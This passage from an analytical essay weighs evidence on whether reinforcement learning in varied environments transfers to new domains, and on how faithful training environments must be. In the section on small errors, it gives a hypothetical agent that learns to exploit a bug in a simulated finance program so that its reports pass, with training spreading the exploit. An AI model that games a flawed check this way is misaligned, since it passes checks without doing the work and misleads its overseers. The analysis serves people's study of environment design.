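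To test that claim, human judges would have to compare essays or plans from the same model before and after training on checkable tasks, without knowing which was which. They would also need to ignore length and confident tone, which training might change without improving the content.

### More environments at the same cost

Amodei's comparison with GPT-2 is about breadth, so the most direct test is to vary the number of environments while holding the amount of computation fixed. For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 small environments by hand. Each generates endless puzzles of one type, such as sorting a list without running any code, and makes them harder whenever the model gets 90% right. They set aside 50 environments for testing and trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. Every model did better on the unseen puzzles when it had trained on more environments.

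A second experiment started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Training on all 400 environments raised its average on six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.4 points. Continuing its original training raised the average by 0.5 points and used over three times as much computing. However, the model had stopped gaining from its original problems, so any new ones might have helped. The first experiment is better evidence that a wider range of environments helps, but it tests transfer only to similar tasks, because the unseen puzzles use the same format of one question and one answer, with no tools.

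A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got a less encouraging result with environments that the model sees as images. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, gradually increased the number of training environments to 200 within a fixed computing budget, and performance sometimes went down. They also compared the full set with two sets of 30, one sampled evenly across categories and one chosen by a method of their own. These are the scores on environments that the models had never practised:

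| Training environments | 4B model, one step | 4B model, many steps | 8B model, one step | 8B model, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 sampled by category | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 chosen by the method | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

The method works as follows:

1. It collects 40 attempts in each environment, half from the small model and half from a stronger one.
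2. GPT-5 divides the attempts into abilities, such as locating a target. This produced 72 core abilities across the 200 environments.
3. The method adds environments one at a time, preferring those that exercise abilities not yet covered. It marks down an environment that resembles one already chosen, or whose training would push the model's weights in the opposite direction.

Removing the last check hurt the most, cutting the relative gain over the untrained model from 40% to 3%. To find out where these conflicts came from, the team converted a set of environments from images to text. Training one model on the whole set, instead of a separate model on each environment, lowered the average score by 10.7% with images but only 1.3% with text. The tasks were otherwise the same, so the images caused most of the drop. This may partly explain why broader training helped more reliably on Zeng and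 colleagues' text puzzles.

The fixed budget also matters, because each environment in a set of 200 gets less than a sixth of the practice it would get in a set of 30. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 200 may not have been fully trained, and a lab with a much larger budget might still do better with all of them. Their result suggests that a small budget shouldn't be spread thinly, and it is good evidence that choosing environments well can help more than having many.

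Other studies report that more environments help, but they change several things at once. *EnvFactory* (2026) found that scores on a tool-use benchmark rose as the number of environments increased from 50 to 75 and then to 85. It describes the smaller second gain as diminishing returns, but the second step added only ten environments, compared with 25 in the first. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared 25,000 real programming-contest problems with 20,000 synthetic ones covering four types of coding task. Training on the synthetic set led to better results in mathematics, but the two sets differed in source as well as variety.

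*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to add environments instead of tasks. It argues that extra tasks in one environment train an agent to do well under a single set of rules, and that only changes in the rules prepare it for new rules. Xi and colleagues found large gains on harder tasks but small gains in other environments, which fits this argument well.

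### What recurs

Gains shrink as tests become less like the training tasks in nearly every study that measured both near and far transfer, whatever the model or subject. Agents' gains drop steeply when they move from the environment they practised in to an unfamiliar one. This is closer to what Patel and Reed would expect than to what Amodei would, but most of these agents had practised in only one environment, and Amodei says such narrow training won't generalise.

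Mixing text-based domains in training does little harm. Cheng and colleagues found this with six kinds of reasoning, Xi and colleagues with five agent environments, and Zhu and colleagues with the text versions of their games. A lab can therefore usually add practice at one kind of work without making the model much worse at others. This makes it more workable to teach skills one at a time, as long as someone can list them.

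When skills transfer, researchers can often identify a shared habit, such as searching for key details. The worst harm also came from a habit, relying on a list of valid actions. This suggests judging an environment more by the habits it rewards, as Zhu and colleagues' selection method tries to do, than by whether it is from the right industry.

Both direct comparisons found that reinforcement learning preserved other abilities better than imitation did. Huan and colleagues also found that it changed the model's choice of words much less. This is probably because a model trained with reinforcement learning practises on its own attempts instead of copying another model's. But reinforcement learning can also damage other abilities, as the losses in the Meta study show.

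### Other explanations for the gains

A test described as new may still resemble the training tasks. Wang and colleagues' training set includes desktop programs for office work and software development, which OSWorld also covers, so part of the gain on OSWorld comes from practice with familiar kinds of program. Domains with different names can also overlap. Predicting the output of code is classed as "simulation" and writing code as "coding", but practice at one is relevant to the other. Mathematics collections often reuse the same competition problems, and Cheng and colleagues discarded 27% of their mathematics problems, mostly as duplicates.

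A model can also improve by learning the expected answer format. Chu and colleagues' base model couldn't learn the card game by reinforcement learning until fine-tuning had taught it to answer in a usable format. Cheng and colleagues guarded against this by training until scores levelled off and by repeating the experiment with a larger model that followed instructions better. Agents can likewise improve by learning the command format of a particular harness. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that studies which add tasks or environments often keep one harness throughout. An agent in such a study might encounter a new website but issue commands in the same format it has practised, while a customer's harness could use a different one.

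Longer reasoning is another possible cause, since a model that has learned to think for longer may do better at everything. Letting DeepSeek's finished V3.2 reason before acting raised its score on one of the software benchmarks from 26.5% to 38.0%. But DeepSeek switched this reasoning off in its experiment with synthetic tasks, so longer reasoning can't explain that result. It can't explain most of the agent results either, because training often made agents briefer. In BabyAI, for example, Xi and colleagues' smaller agent went from about 11 turns per task to four. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, answers grew longer in mathematics and science but shorter in coding, logic and tables. Huan and colleagues' mathematics model is harder to judge, because they compared it with a base model that hadn't learned to reason at length.

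The hardest explanation to rule out is that the model already knew the test domain. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which Qwen models improved at mathematics with random or even incorrect rewards. If that can happen, a model's mathematics scores could rise after practice on logic puzzles even if the puzzles taught it nothing about mathematics. A researcher could check by training a second model on the same puzzles with random rewards and counting only the first model's additional improvement as transfer. Many models have also had relevant practice before an experiment begins. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that one of its comparison models, Qwen3-32B, had already been trained with reinforcement learning on synthetic tool-use tasks.

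Liu and colleagues controlled this earlier exposure. Their supervised warm-up included examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld but none from Sokoban. After reinforcement learning on Sokoban, the WebShop score fell by 56% without the warm-up and by only 11% with it. After reinforcement learning on WebShop, the Sokoban score rose by 2% without the warm-up and fell by 36% with it. How well training in one environment appears to transfer can therefore depend on the model's earlier training.

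Whether practice teaches a skill or brings out something the model learned from text matters a great deal for deciding which environments to buy, though it matters little to a company that only wants a better model. Almost any practice may improve a model at work that people have written about at length, so the case for building a special environment is strongest for work that people have written little about.

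## What current frontier models show about transfer

Most of those experiments used small models trained in a handful of environments, while Amodei's claim is about large models trained in a great many. Anyone can now test such large models, but the results are hard to interpret because their makers keep the training environments secret.

A model's performance in a new domain doesn't by itself show whether skills transferred. If a new model designs footbridges well, it may have carried over habits from mathematics and coding, or its developer may have bought 2,000 bridge-design tasks to train it on. A model that does badly may have transferred nothing, or it may understand bridges well enough but be unable to look back at the drawing it made ten minutes earlier.

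A rough calculation with invented percentages shows how much labs' secrecy about their training environments matters. If varied practice produces general ability, assume a model has an 80% chance of passing a test in a new field. If environments teach skills one at a time, it passes only if the lab trained it for that field, and outsiders put the chance of that at 50%. A pass then multiplies the odds in favor of general ability by 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, which moves an undecided person from 50% to 62%. If the lab could show that it had no environments for that field, a model that learns skills one at a time might have only a 5% chance of passing. A pass would then multiply the odds by 16 and move that person from 50% to 94%.

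### Games without instructions

One way around the secrecy is to write a test that resembles nothing a lab could have trained on. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions in AI reasoning, attempted this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of original video games launched in March 2026. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and the option to click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover what the keys do, how the objects affect one another and how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and the later ones combine what the player has learned so far.

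The designers tried to make previous knowledge useless. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers avoided resemblance to existing video games. They considered two games too alike if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also ran players that chose actions at random for up to a million steps, to check that nobody could get past the later levels by luck.

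People can solve all of the games, most of them in a few minutes. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes relative to that baseline, so blind trial and error scores poorly.

In March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in a more favorable one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% in the more favorable setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

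The two September scores came from different harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI's context-management tools, which keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations. These tools add no knowledge of the games, but they let the model use its earlier reasoning, which human players can do without help. This weakens the argument in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) that the higher score should be discounted because of the harness. With OpenAI's tools, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best score in the standard harness at the highest setting.

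So the gap is mainly a lesson about failures. Someone who had seen only the 62.7% would have badly underestimated how well Astra can learn a new game, and the same may be true of the earlier models. In late July, before Astra's release, a system called Tycho solved all the public demonstration games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Tycho gave a model one continuous conversation per game and a way to build and test a working copy of the rules. (Its developers could study the public games, though, which makes the result less impressive than one on hidden games.)

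Astra may have practised on games like these. The games in the official test are hidden, but a lab can write its own. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something similar had already happened with the foundation's earlier puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on them, the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, which are the codes used in the puzzle files, although the prompt had not mentioned them. The paper also describes how a lab could cover a whole class of puzzles by having a model write new ones, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times.

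The new games would suit that method because they run very fast, behave the same way every time and show clearly who has won. OpenAI had about six months to use it. There is no direct evidence that it did, and Astra's general improvement may fully explain its score. But a high score here doesn't require a broadly capable model. Faisal reports that a team called Tufa Labs won the foundation's own ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline.

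Even on the least generous assumption, Astra had to work out the rules of each hidden game as it played, and it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they eventually won, but this prediction proved wrong within six months. The result is strong evidence against the idea that models can't learn anything substantial during a task, at least when the task lasts a few minutes and has fixed rules. It resembles AdA's success in XLand, at a much higher level. It is only weak evidence that practice at coding or office work produced the ability, because practice on similar games could have produced it too. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization but doesn't consider Astra to be AGI.

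### Longer tasks and matters of judgment

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has studied work closer to what people are paid for. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that take people much longer than the old ones. On new tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) writes more loosely, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

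This progress is very fast, but most of it is on software tasks that a program can score, which labs have the most reason to train models on. It belongs near the bottom of the ladder used for the controlled experiments, with new and harder instances of familiar work. Both Patel and Amodei would have predicted this progress.

METR also included tasks without checkable answers, which bear directly on Amodei's claim that gains spread from checkable work to the rest. In one task, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Faisal notes that OpenAI has found a similar weakness in its own data. Yet Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score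 tasks.

These findings are compatible. If METR's staff count only the designs they would use, the count stays at zero while the designs improve from hopeless to nearly good enough, just as the pass rate on a hard coding task stays at zero until the model first solves it. Amodei seems to be right that models improve at checkable and uncheckable work together, but they have improved more slowly at uncheckable work, roughly as Patel would expect. Some of their improvement at uncheckable work may come from training on human preferences and rubrics, not from practice at coding.

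The philosophical task poses another problem for optimists about transfer. Pretraining text contains a huge amount of philosophy, including many arguments followed by objections. If practice at almost anything brings out what a model has read, as the experiments with mathematics and science suggest, it should have helped with this task too.

### Language models that control robots

Robots look like a better test of transfer, because a language model's ordinary customers don't need it to move an arm. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. There are ten tasks, and for each one the procedure is:

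1. The model gets a simple goal, such as adding a number on an abacus or carrying a box to a shelf.
2. It has five practice episodes, each in a new scene, and can write notes and code as it goes.
3. The testers keep those files and discard everything else.
4. The model attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and details, starting each time from a copy of its files.

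GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, using the abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none finished an episode with a single item of laundry in the washing machine.

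The gains extend to physical robots. The robotics company XDOF had models operate a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The newer model could tie a knot and spread out a T-shirt. No model had spread out the T-shirt in 143 earlier attempts.

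General language models now outrank specialised robot models, which have trained on demonstrations of robots at work. They hold the first two places in the ranking in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published by Playground, which sells evaluations of robot models. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, however. Slightly older language models had more mixed results in a simulated contest called RoboColiseum. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, all four language models tested beat the specialised ones at following instructions and spatial understanding, but lost to a specialised model called Paimon at complex handling such as opening doors and pouring.

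Some of these failures come from the interface. In RoboColiseum, a model recognised a cooking pot but picked it up awkwardly and failed, then succeeded once the testers told it to hold the handles. A model that had put a block into a box in all four layouts succeeded in only two after the testers removed its record of earlier actions. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller or have simple tools for orienting themselves. The results of a "robot skill" test can therefore depend heavily on what the testers connect the model to.

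Astra is also too slow for most practical uses because it has to stop for seconds at a time to think about its next movement (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

It is unclear whether this is transfer. OpenAI promoted Astra's skill at using computers and building three-dimensional models of things like a car's transmission, which made people wonder about robots. Practice at placing gears in a design program could well help a model place a gripper. But OpenAI may also have trained Astra in robot environments. It has people who could build them, since the person whose demonstration of Astra painting the Golden Gate Bridge went viral works on robotics there.

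Astra does best when the hard part is working out what to do, and worst with soft or fragile objects that require a feel for handling. This looks more like a model applying skills from elsewhere than one drilled on robots, since a lab that had set out to build household robot environments would surely have included a dishwasher. The pattern moderately favors the views of Amodei and Greenblatt. It also suggests a limit to transfer, because training on tasks like spreadsheet work doesn't seem to teach a model how a wet towel behaves.

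### Designing proteins

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, makes a similar case in biology. Researchers usually design new proteins with specialized models such as RFdiffusion. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 the 3D structures of five target proteins and had it use only reasoning and ordinary code to design small proteins that would bind to them.

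Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequence for each shape and chose which candidates to test. A partner company, Onava, tested 322 designs in the laboratory, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) notes that RFdiffusion's original paper reported 19%, though the two figures come from separate experiments. The successes were also concentrated, with 18 for one target, eight for another, and five, three and one for the rest, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026).

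Because specialised models helped, it is hard to say how much of the 10.9% is due to GPT-6.2. A good control would run shapes from a much cruder program through the same models and measure how many bind. If 9% did, little of the result would be due to GPT-6.2, and if only 0.1% did, nearly all of it would be.

In a second experiment, OpenAI's models rewrote the binding loops of six small antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound to the target. The success rate was higher than in the first experiment, but the problem was easier because the starting structure already works. Results on computer-scored tests were mixed. On MotifBench, which requires building a protein around a fixed piece, an internal OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8%, but GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. OpenAI's models are still weak at predicting a protein's whole structure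 from its sequence, and OpenAI cautions that they may have memorised parts of some benchmarks.

This is weaker evidence of transfer than the robot results. People have written a lot about proteins, so the model had plenty to draw on. MotifBench also shows that a program can score a design without a laboratory, so an AI developer could train a model on protein design cheaply. The experiment shows that a field may not need its own model, but it can't show that the field needed no environments.

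### Is coding the skill that transfers?

In the robot and protein cases, and in some of the games, the models did much of their work by writing programs. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote programs for one maze game to find routes, fight guards, predict patrols, and check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

This suggests a position between Amodei's and Patel's. Labs have given models more practice at coding than at almost anything else, and many problems become coding problems once someone can measure the result. A model that codes well can then work in a new field without having practised there, if it can compute an answer and check whether the answer worked. Coding skill would help much less with laundry, or with deciding which evaluation METR's researchers would want. This matches the uneven results fairly well. It also fits DeepSeek's finding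 that coding and search practice did nothing for customer service, where the agent mostly has to look things up and follow a policy.

Coding can't be the whole explanation, because Astra reached 99.9% on the games without being able to run code. It took notes in a code-like shorthand that it made up as it went. Testers could measure how much coding matters by repeating the robot and protein tests with code execution switched off.

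### What labs would have to disclose

Labs could make these cases far more informative without releasing any training tasks, most simply by publishing the number of tasks in each field and format. If OpenAI stated that Astra had practised on no robots and no grid games, the results above would be strong evidence against the view that environments teach skills one at a time. If Astra had instead practised on 50,000 grid games, its ARC-AGI-3 score would be almost no evidence of transfer from other work.

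Counts of environments depend on how the lab defines its categories, and an environment labelled "spatial reasoning" might effectively be a robot simulator. An outside evaluator could avoid this problem by searching the lab's tasks for those most similar to a private test and publishing only how many there were and how similar they were. The lab could also release scores for the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

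The best evidence on transfer would come from a lab agreeing in advance with an evaluator to leave one field, say insurance claims, out of its next model's reinforcement learning. The evaluator could then test the model in that field on release. The lab would lose some performance in one small market, but the test would be a frontier-scale version of experiments that academics can run only on small models.

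This sort of access has a partial precedent. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could remove anything non-public from the report, and METR could say whether its findings depended on the removed material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A list of training environments would be at least as useful to competitors, so labs would probably resist publishing one. But readers only need an evaluator to tell them whether the list included environments involving robots or insurance claims.

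## Which features of real use must an environment reproduce?

Even a complete list of a lab's environments wouldn't show how closely each one resembles the work it simulates. An environment labelled "expense reports" might be a near-perfect copy of a company's finance program, or just a few database commands and a tidy list of receipts. Suppliers price the two very differently, so a lab needs to know which differences matter.

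Suppose an employee who has just come back from a conference in Lisbon asks an agent to "do my expenses". The agent has to find the receipts in the employee's email, enter each one in the finance program, choose the right cost codes and send the report to a manager. A training environment can differ from this job in six respects:

| Feature | The real job | A cheap environment |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Screenshots of the program, through the employer's harness | A text list of buttons, through the lab's harness |
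| Behavior of the software | A hotel bill over the limit needs a second approver | The program accepts any amount |
| Mix of tasks | Lost receipts, shared dinners, three currencies | Ten clear receipts in euros |
| Conduct of users | The employee answers a question with "no idea, ask Marta" | The user gives every detail in the first message |
| Grader | The finance department pays the claim or sends it back | A program compares the total with a stored figure |
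| Length and interruptions | 80 steps over three days, with an expired login and a late receipt | 15 steps in one sitting |

An environment can reproduce one feature of real use accurately and another very poorly. For example, a copy of an application may include every button but come with a simulated user who, unlike real users, never forgets anything.

### How small errors add up

A simple bound shows how much the first kinds of error could matter. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened so far, the environment's response differs from the real one with probability at most e. Now imagine running the same agent in both settings with the same random choices. Until the first difference, the agent sees the same things and therefore does the same things. The chance of getting through H steps without any difference is at least (1−e)^H, and in that case both attempts end in the same state.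 So the two success rates can differ by at most:

1 − (1−e)^H

If the grader gives the wrong verdict on a share g of attempts, the score can be off by a further g. The first part grows quickly with length:

| Error per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 points | 4.9 points | 18.1 points |
| 0.5% | 4.9 points | 22.2 points | 63.3 points |
| 2% | 18.3 points | 63.6 points | 98.2 points |

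This is a worst case, because it assumes that every difference turns a success into a failure or the reverse. A copy that writes dates in the wrong format differs from the original at nearly every step, but an agent that can read both formats succeeds just as often. Errors can also offset one another when a copy is too strict in one place and too lenient in another.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, prove a related bound for agents that can earn rewards at every step. They use it to argue that a simulator has to get the rewards and the consequences of actions right, but needn't reproduce every detail of the original software. Their argument seems correct, but the bound is weak. With an effective length of 50 steps and an error of 0.5%, it guarantees an improvement in the real setting only if the improvement in the simulator exceeds 98%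 of the highest possible reward.

Training makes this problem worse. The bound still holds for a trained agent if e is the maximum over everything the agent might do, but nobody can measure that maximum. A builder measures how often the copy is wrong when an existing agent uses it, and training then changes what the agent does. Suppose the copied finance program has a bug, so that saving a report twice clears the warning about the hotel bill. If the agent happens to do this in two of 64 attempts, and only those two pass, GRPO gives each an advantage of +5.6, just as it did for the leap-day fix. Before long the agent saves every report twice, and an error that was rare before training affects almost every attempt.

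### Variety in place of accuracy

Robotics researchers faced this problem long before language agents existed, because no simulator reproduces friction, lighting or worn gears exactly. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin and colleagues (2017) randomly varied the colors, textures, lighting and camera position in their simulated images instead of trying to make them realistic, so that a real photograph would look like one more variation. A network trained only on these images located real objects to within about 1.5 centimeters, accurately enough for a robot arm to pick them up.

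Tobin and colleagues varied what the robot saw, and later work also varied the physics. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a network in simulations with different friction, cube sizes and many other properties, and widened the ranges as the network improved. The network controlled the hand, while a standard algorithm chose which faces to turn. The real hand solved the cube in 60% of trials from moderately hard starting positions and 20% from the hardest ones. The network had a memory, so it could adjust to the particular hand and cube.

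Randomising an environment in this way makes the agent's success depend less on the details that differ, but it doesn't reduce e, since each random version is as wrong as before. It can work only for details the builder thought to vary. An expense agent that has practised with fifty menu layouts should cope with a new one, but if none of the fifty programs required a second approver, it may get stuck when one is needed, as the XLand agent did at the chasm.

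### The harness

An office agent will often run in a harness that its developer didn't write, so that harness will very likely differ from the one used in training. Even small differences can lower performance a lot. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a harness that kept only the three most recent turns. With that harness, the model scored 22.6% on τ²-bench, a test with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. With the full history, its score fell to 9.4%, below the untrained model's 15.8%. The full history contained everything in the shortened one, so the drop came from the unfamiliar format, not from missing information. The same change lowered the score by less than three points on BFCLv3, a test of calling software functions, and a model trained on full histories scored about 16% on τ²-bench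 with either the full or the shortened history.

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar weakness in coding agents, which can come to depend on how one harness orders earlier messages. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) reports an experiment in which the harness changed along with the model during training. Removing the added tools and automatic checks afterwards lowered scores by up to 7.7 percentage points, but the benefit of written advice on repair strategies lasted after the advice was removed.

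A developer can avoid the mismatch by training in the harness it sells. The coding models in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) do reinforcement learning with the same tools, message format and control software that customers use. Their earlier supervised training includes attempts from three outside harnesses, because customers may use harnesses other than the developer's.

The other remedy is to vary the harness. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* describes the most systematic attempt:

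1. The researchers divided a harness into five parts: the standing instructions, the tools, the feedback, the handling of history and the working procedure.
2. They wrote three versions of each part, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses.
3. They chose 18 for training, so that every version of one part appeared with every version of another exactly twice.
4. They tested the trained model on 18 other combinations, and on Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial harness.

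These are the scores of a 4-billion-parameter model on office-style tasks that involve a folder of files:

| Training with GRPO | Unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 33.9% |
| One harness | 37.3% | 39.0% |
| 18 harnesses | 52.8% | 45.4% |

Claude Code is the harder test because the unseen combinations consist of familiar parts. The gain there is smaller but still clear. On a set of more difficult professional tasks, the score in Claude Code was 6.8% before training, 5.8% after training in one harness, and 14.8% after training in 18. Using a variety of harnesses helped less with PPO, the older training method.

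*OpenForgeRL* (2026) found that some skill learned in one harness carries over to others. A model trained only in the ZeroClaw harness gained 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in OpenAI's Codex. A model trained in all three gained 9.5 points in OpenClaw and 20.3 in Codex, but those gains don't show transfer to a new harness, since it had trained in both.

Another experiment found little benefit from training on several harnesses. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on attempts from four coding harnesses. Reinforcement learning raised its average score in those four by less than one point and produced no measurable gain in a fifth. But the model learned from a fixed set of recorded attempts at 183 tasks, while the harness-scaling study had 13,500 tasks and collected fresh attempts throughout, and variety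 can't help much when the model learns so little from training. Le and colleagues also found that solve rates ranged from 2.1% in the worst harness to 9.3% in the best, a far bigger difference than any of their training methods made. Some of that difference may have nothing to do with the model's familiarity with each harness, since one harness can suit a small model better than another.

### Copied websites

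The most direct test of copied software comes from Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, a Microsoft paper on agents that use a web browser. They built working copies of four sites, had a strong model complete tasks there, and trained a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate its successful attempts. Then they tested the smaller model on the live sites:

| | Allrecipes | Apple | Hugging Face | GitHub | Combined |
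|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without practice on the copies | 87.5% | 68.8% | 59.5% | 75.6% | 73.4% |
| With practice on the copies | 92.5% | 81.3% | 73.0% | 85.4% | 83.4% |

The model trained on the copies gained ten points, even though the copies had different layouts from the real sites and lacked their advertisements, delays and changing content. However, the comparison model had trained on only a small amount of data from unrelated sites, so part of the gain may come from extra practice rather than from the copies' likeness to the real sites. Training a third model on copies of four other sites would show how much the likeness mattered. The model trained on the original copies also learned by imitation. With reinforcement learning, it would have had more opportunity to exploit faults in the copies.

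In the same paper, the new model's predecessor had learned only from the open web, where a training agent can't log in to anyone's accounts, so it had no practice with software that requires a login. It completed 18.8% of tasks in six imitation programs for things like email and scheduling. The new model, after practising in them, completed 71.8%. An expense program also requires a login, so developers can hardly train an agent on it without a copy or a test account.

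An environment's resemblance to the sites an agent will later use still matters somewhat. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that practice on automatically checked synthetic websites improved a small agent's scores on all three outside benchmarks, with the largest gains on the two whose sites had a similar structure to the synthetic ones. Variety may replace some of this resemblance. *TimeWarp* (2026) describes an environment with several versions of the same sites, which lets an agent learn to cope when a site changes its design. Even an exact copy of today's finance program would become inaccurate when the program was next redesigned.

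Generated software can contain many bugs and still be useful for training. Wang and colleagues had two models inspect 100 of their environments; one found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. Most of the bugs affected only a few tools or unusual inputs, but they made about one task in eight impossible. Training in these environments still raised scores on every outside benchmark. Having too few environments was much more harmful, and training in only ten made the model perform much worse than with no training.

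### Software played by a language model

A developer can have a language model generate the software's responses instead of writing the software. For example, if the agent writes "submit report 114", the model returns "Report 114 submitted for approval". The model can imitate anything described in its training data.

DreamGym, the system that Chen and colleagues built at Meta, uses an 8-billion-parameter model in this role. It learns from recorded attempts in the original software, and reasons about what the agent's action would do before it writes the next page. It also makes up harder variations on tasks that the agent solves about half the time. The researchers trained three agents this way and tested them in the original software. These are their average success rates with GRPO:

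| Practice | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 steps in the original software | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| Simulated software only | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| Simulated, then 5,000 steps in the original | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

The simulated practice was nearly as good as the original in WebShop and somewhat worse in ALFWorld. A little practice in the original afterwards more than made up the difference. WebArena's websites are slow to reset, and the researchers could run only four sessions at once, so the simulation's advantage there is mostly one of convenience. (The paper's text puts its WebArena results above 30%, but its table of results gives 9% to 15%.)

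The "simulated only" agents never used the original software, but their simulator was trained on 3,600 recorded attempts in WebShop, 5,200 in ALFWorld and 4,800 in WebArena. All three are themselves imitations of shops, homes and websites. The experiment shows that a model can stand in for a program when it has been trained on thousands of recordings of that program. A developer may not have that many recordings of a company's finance system.

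Simulators make a great many mistakes when an action changes several things at once. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, gave seven leading models the exact state of a program, a command and the code that carries it out, and asked for the response and the new state. The models ran without extended reasoning. When the command changed nothing, they got the state right at least 99% of the time. When it did change something, they got the whole new state right in only 10% to 23% of cases, and with five changes no model exceeded 4%. (Some of the missed details, such as the exact time of an update, were impossible to predict.)

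Submitting an expense report, for example, changes the report's status, the manager's approval list, the amount the company owes the employee and the department's remaining budget. A simulator may confirm the submission correctly but fail to update the budget, and the agent would not notice until it checked the budget, say, twenty steps later. When a command made at least three changes and the predicted state was wrong, four of the seven models still gave the agent the right message in 50% to 64% of cases.

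If all those errors mattered, the bound would be close to 100 points after a few steps, and DreamGym could not have worked. Evidently an agent can learn to search for products and compare them even if the simulated shop's records are inconsistent. Inconsistent records would do more harm in training an expense agent, because much of its job is keeping records consistent.

Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They trained models on the same tasks and tools, either with GPT-5 making up the responses or with real code and a database. Separately, they tried different graders in the environments that ran real code. Putting the two experiments together gives a surprising result:

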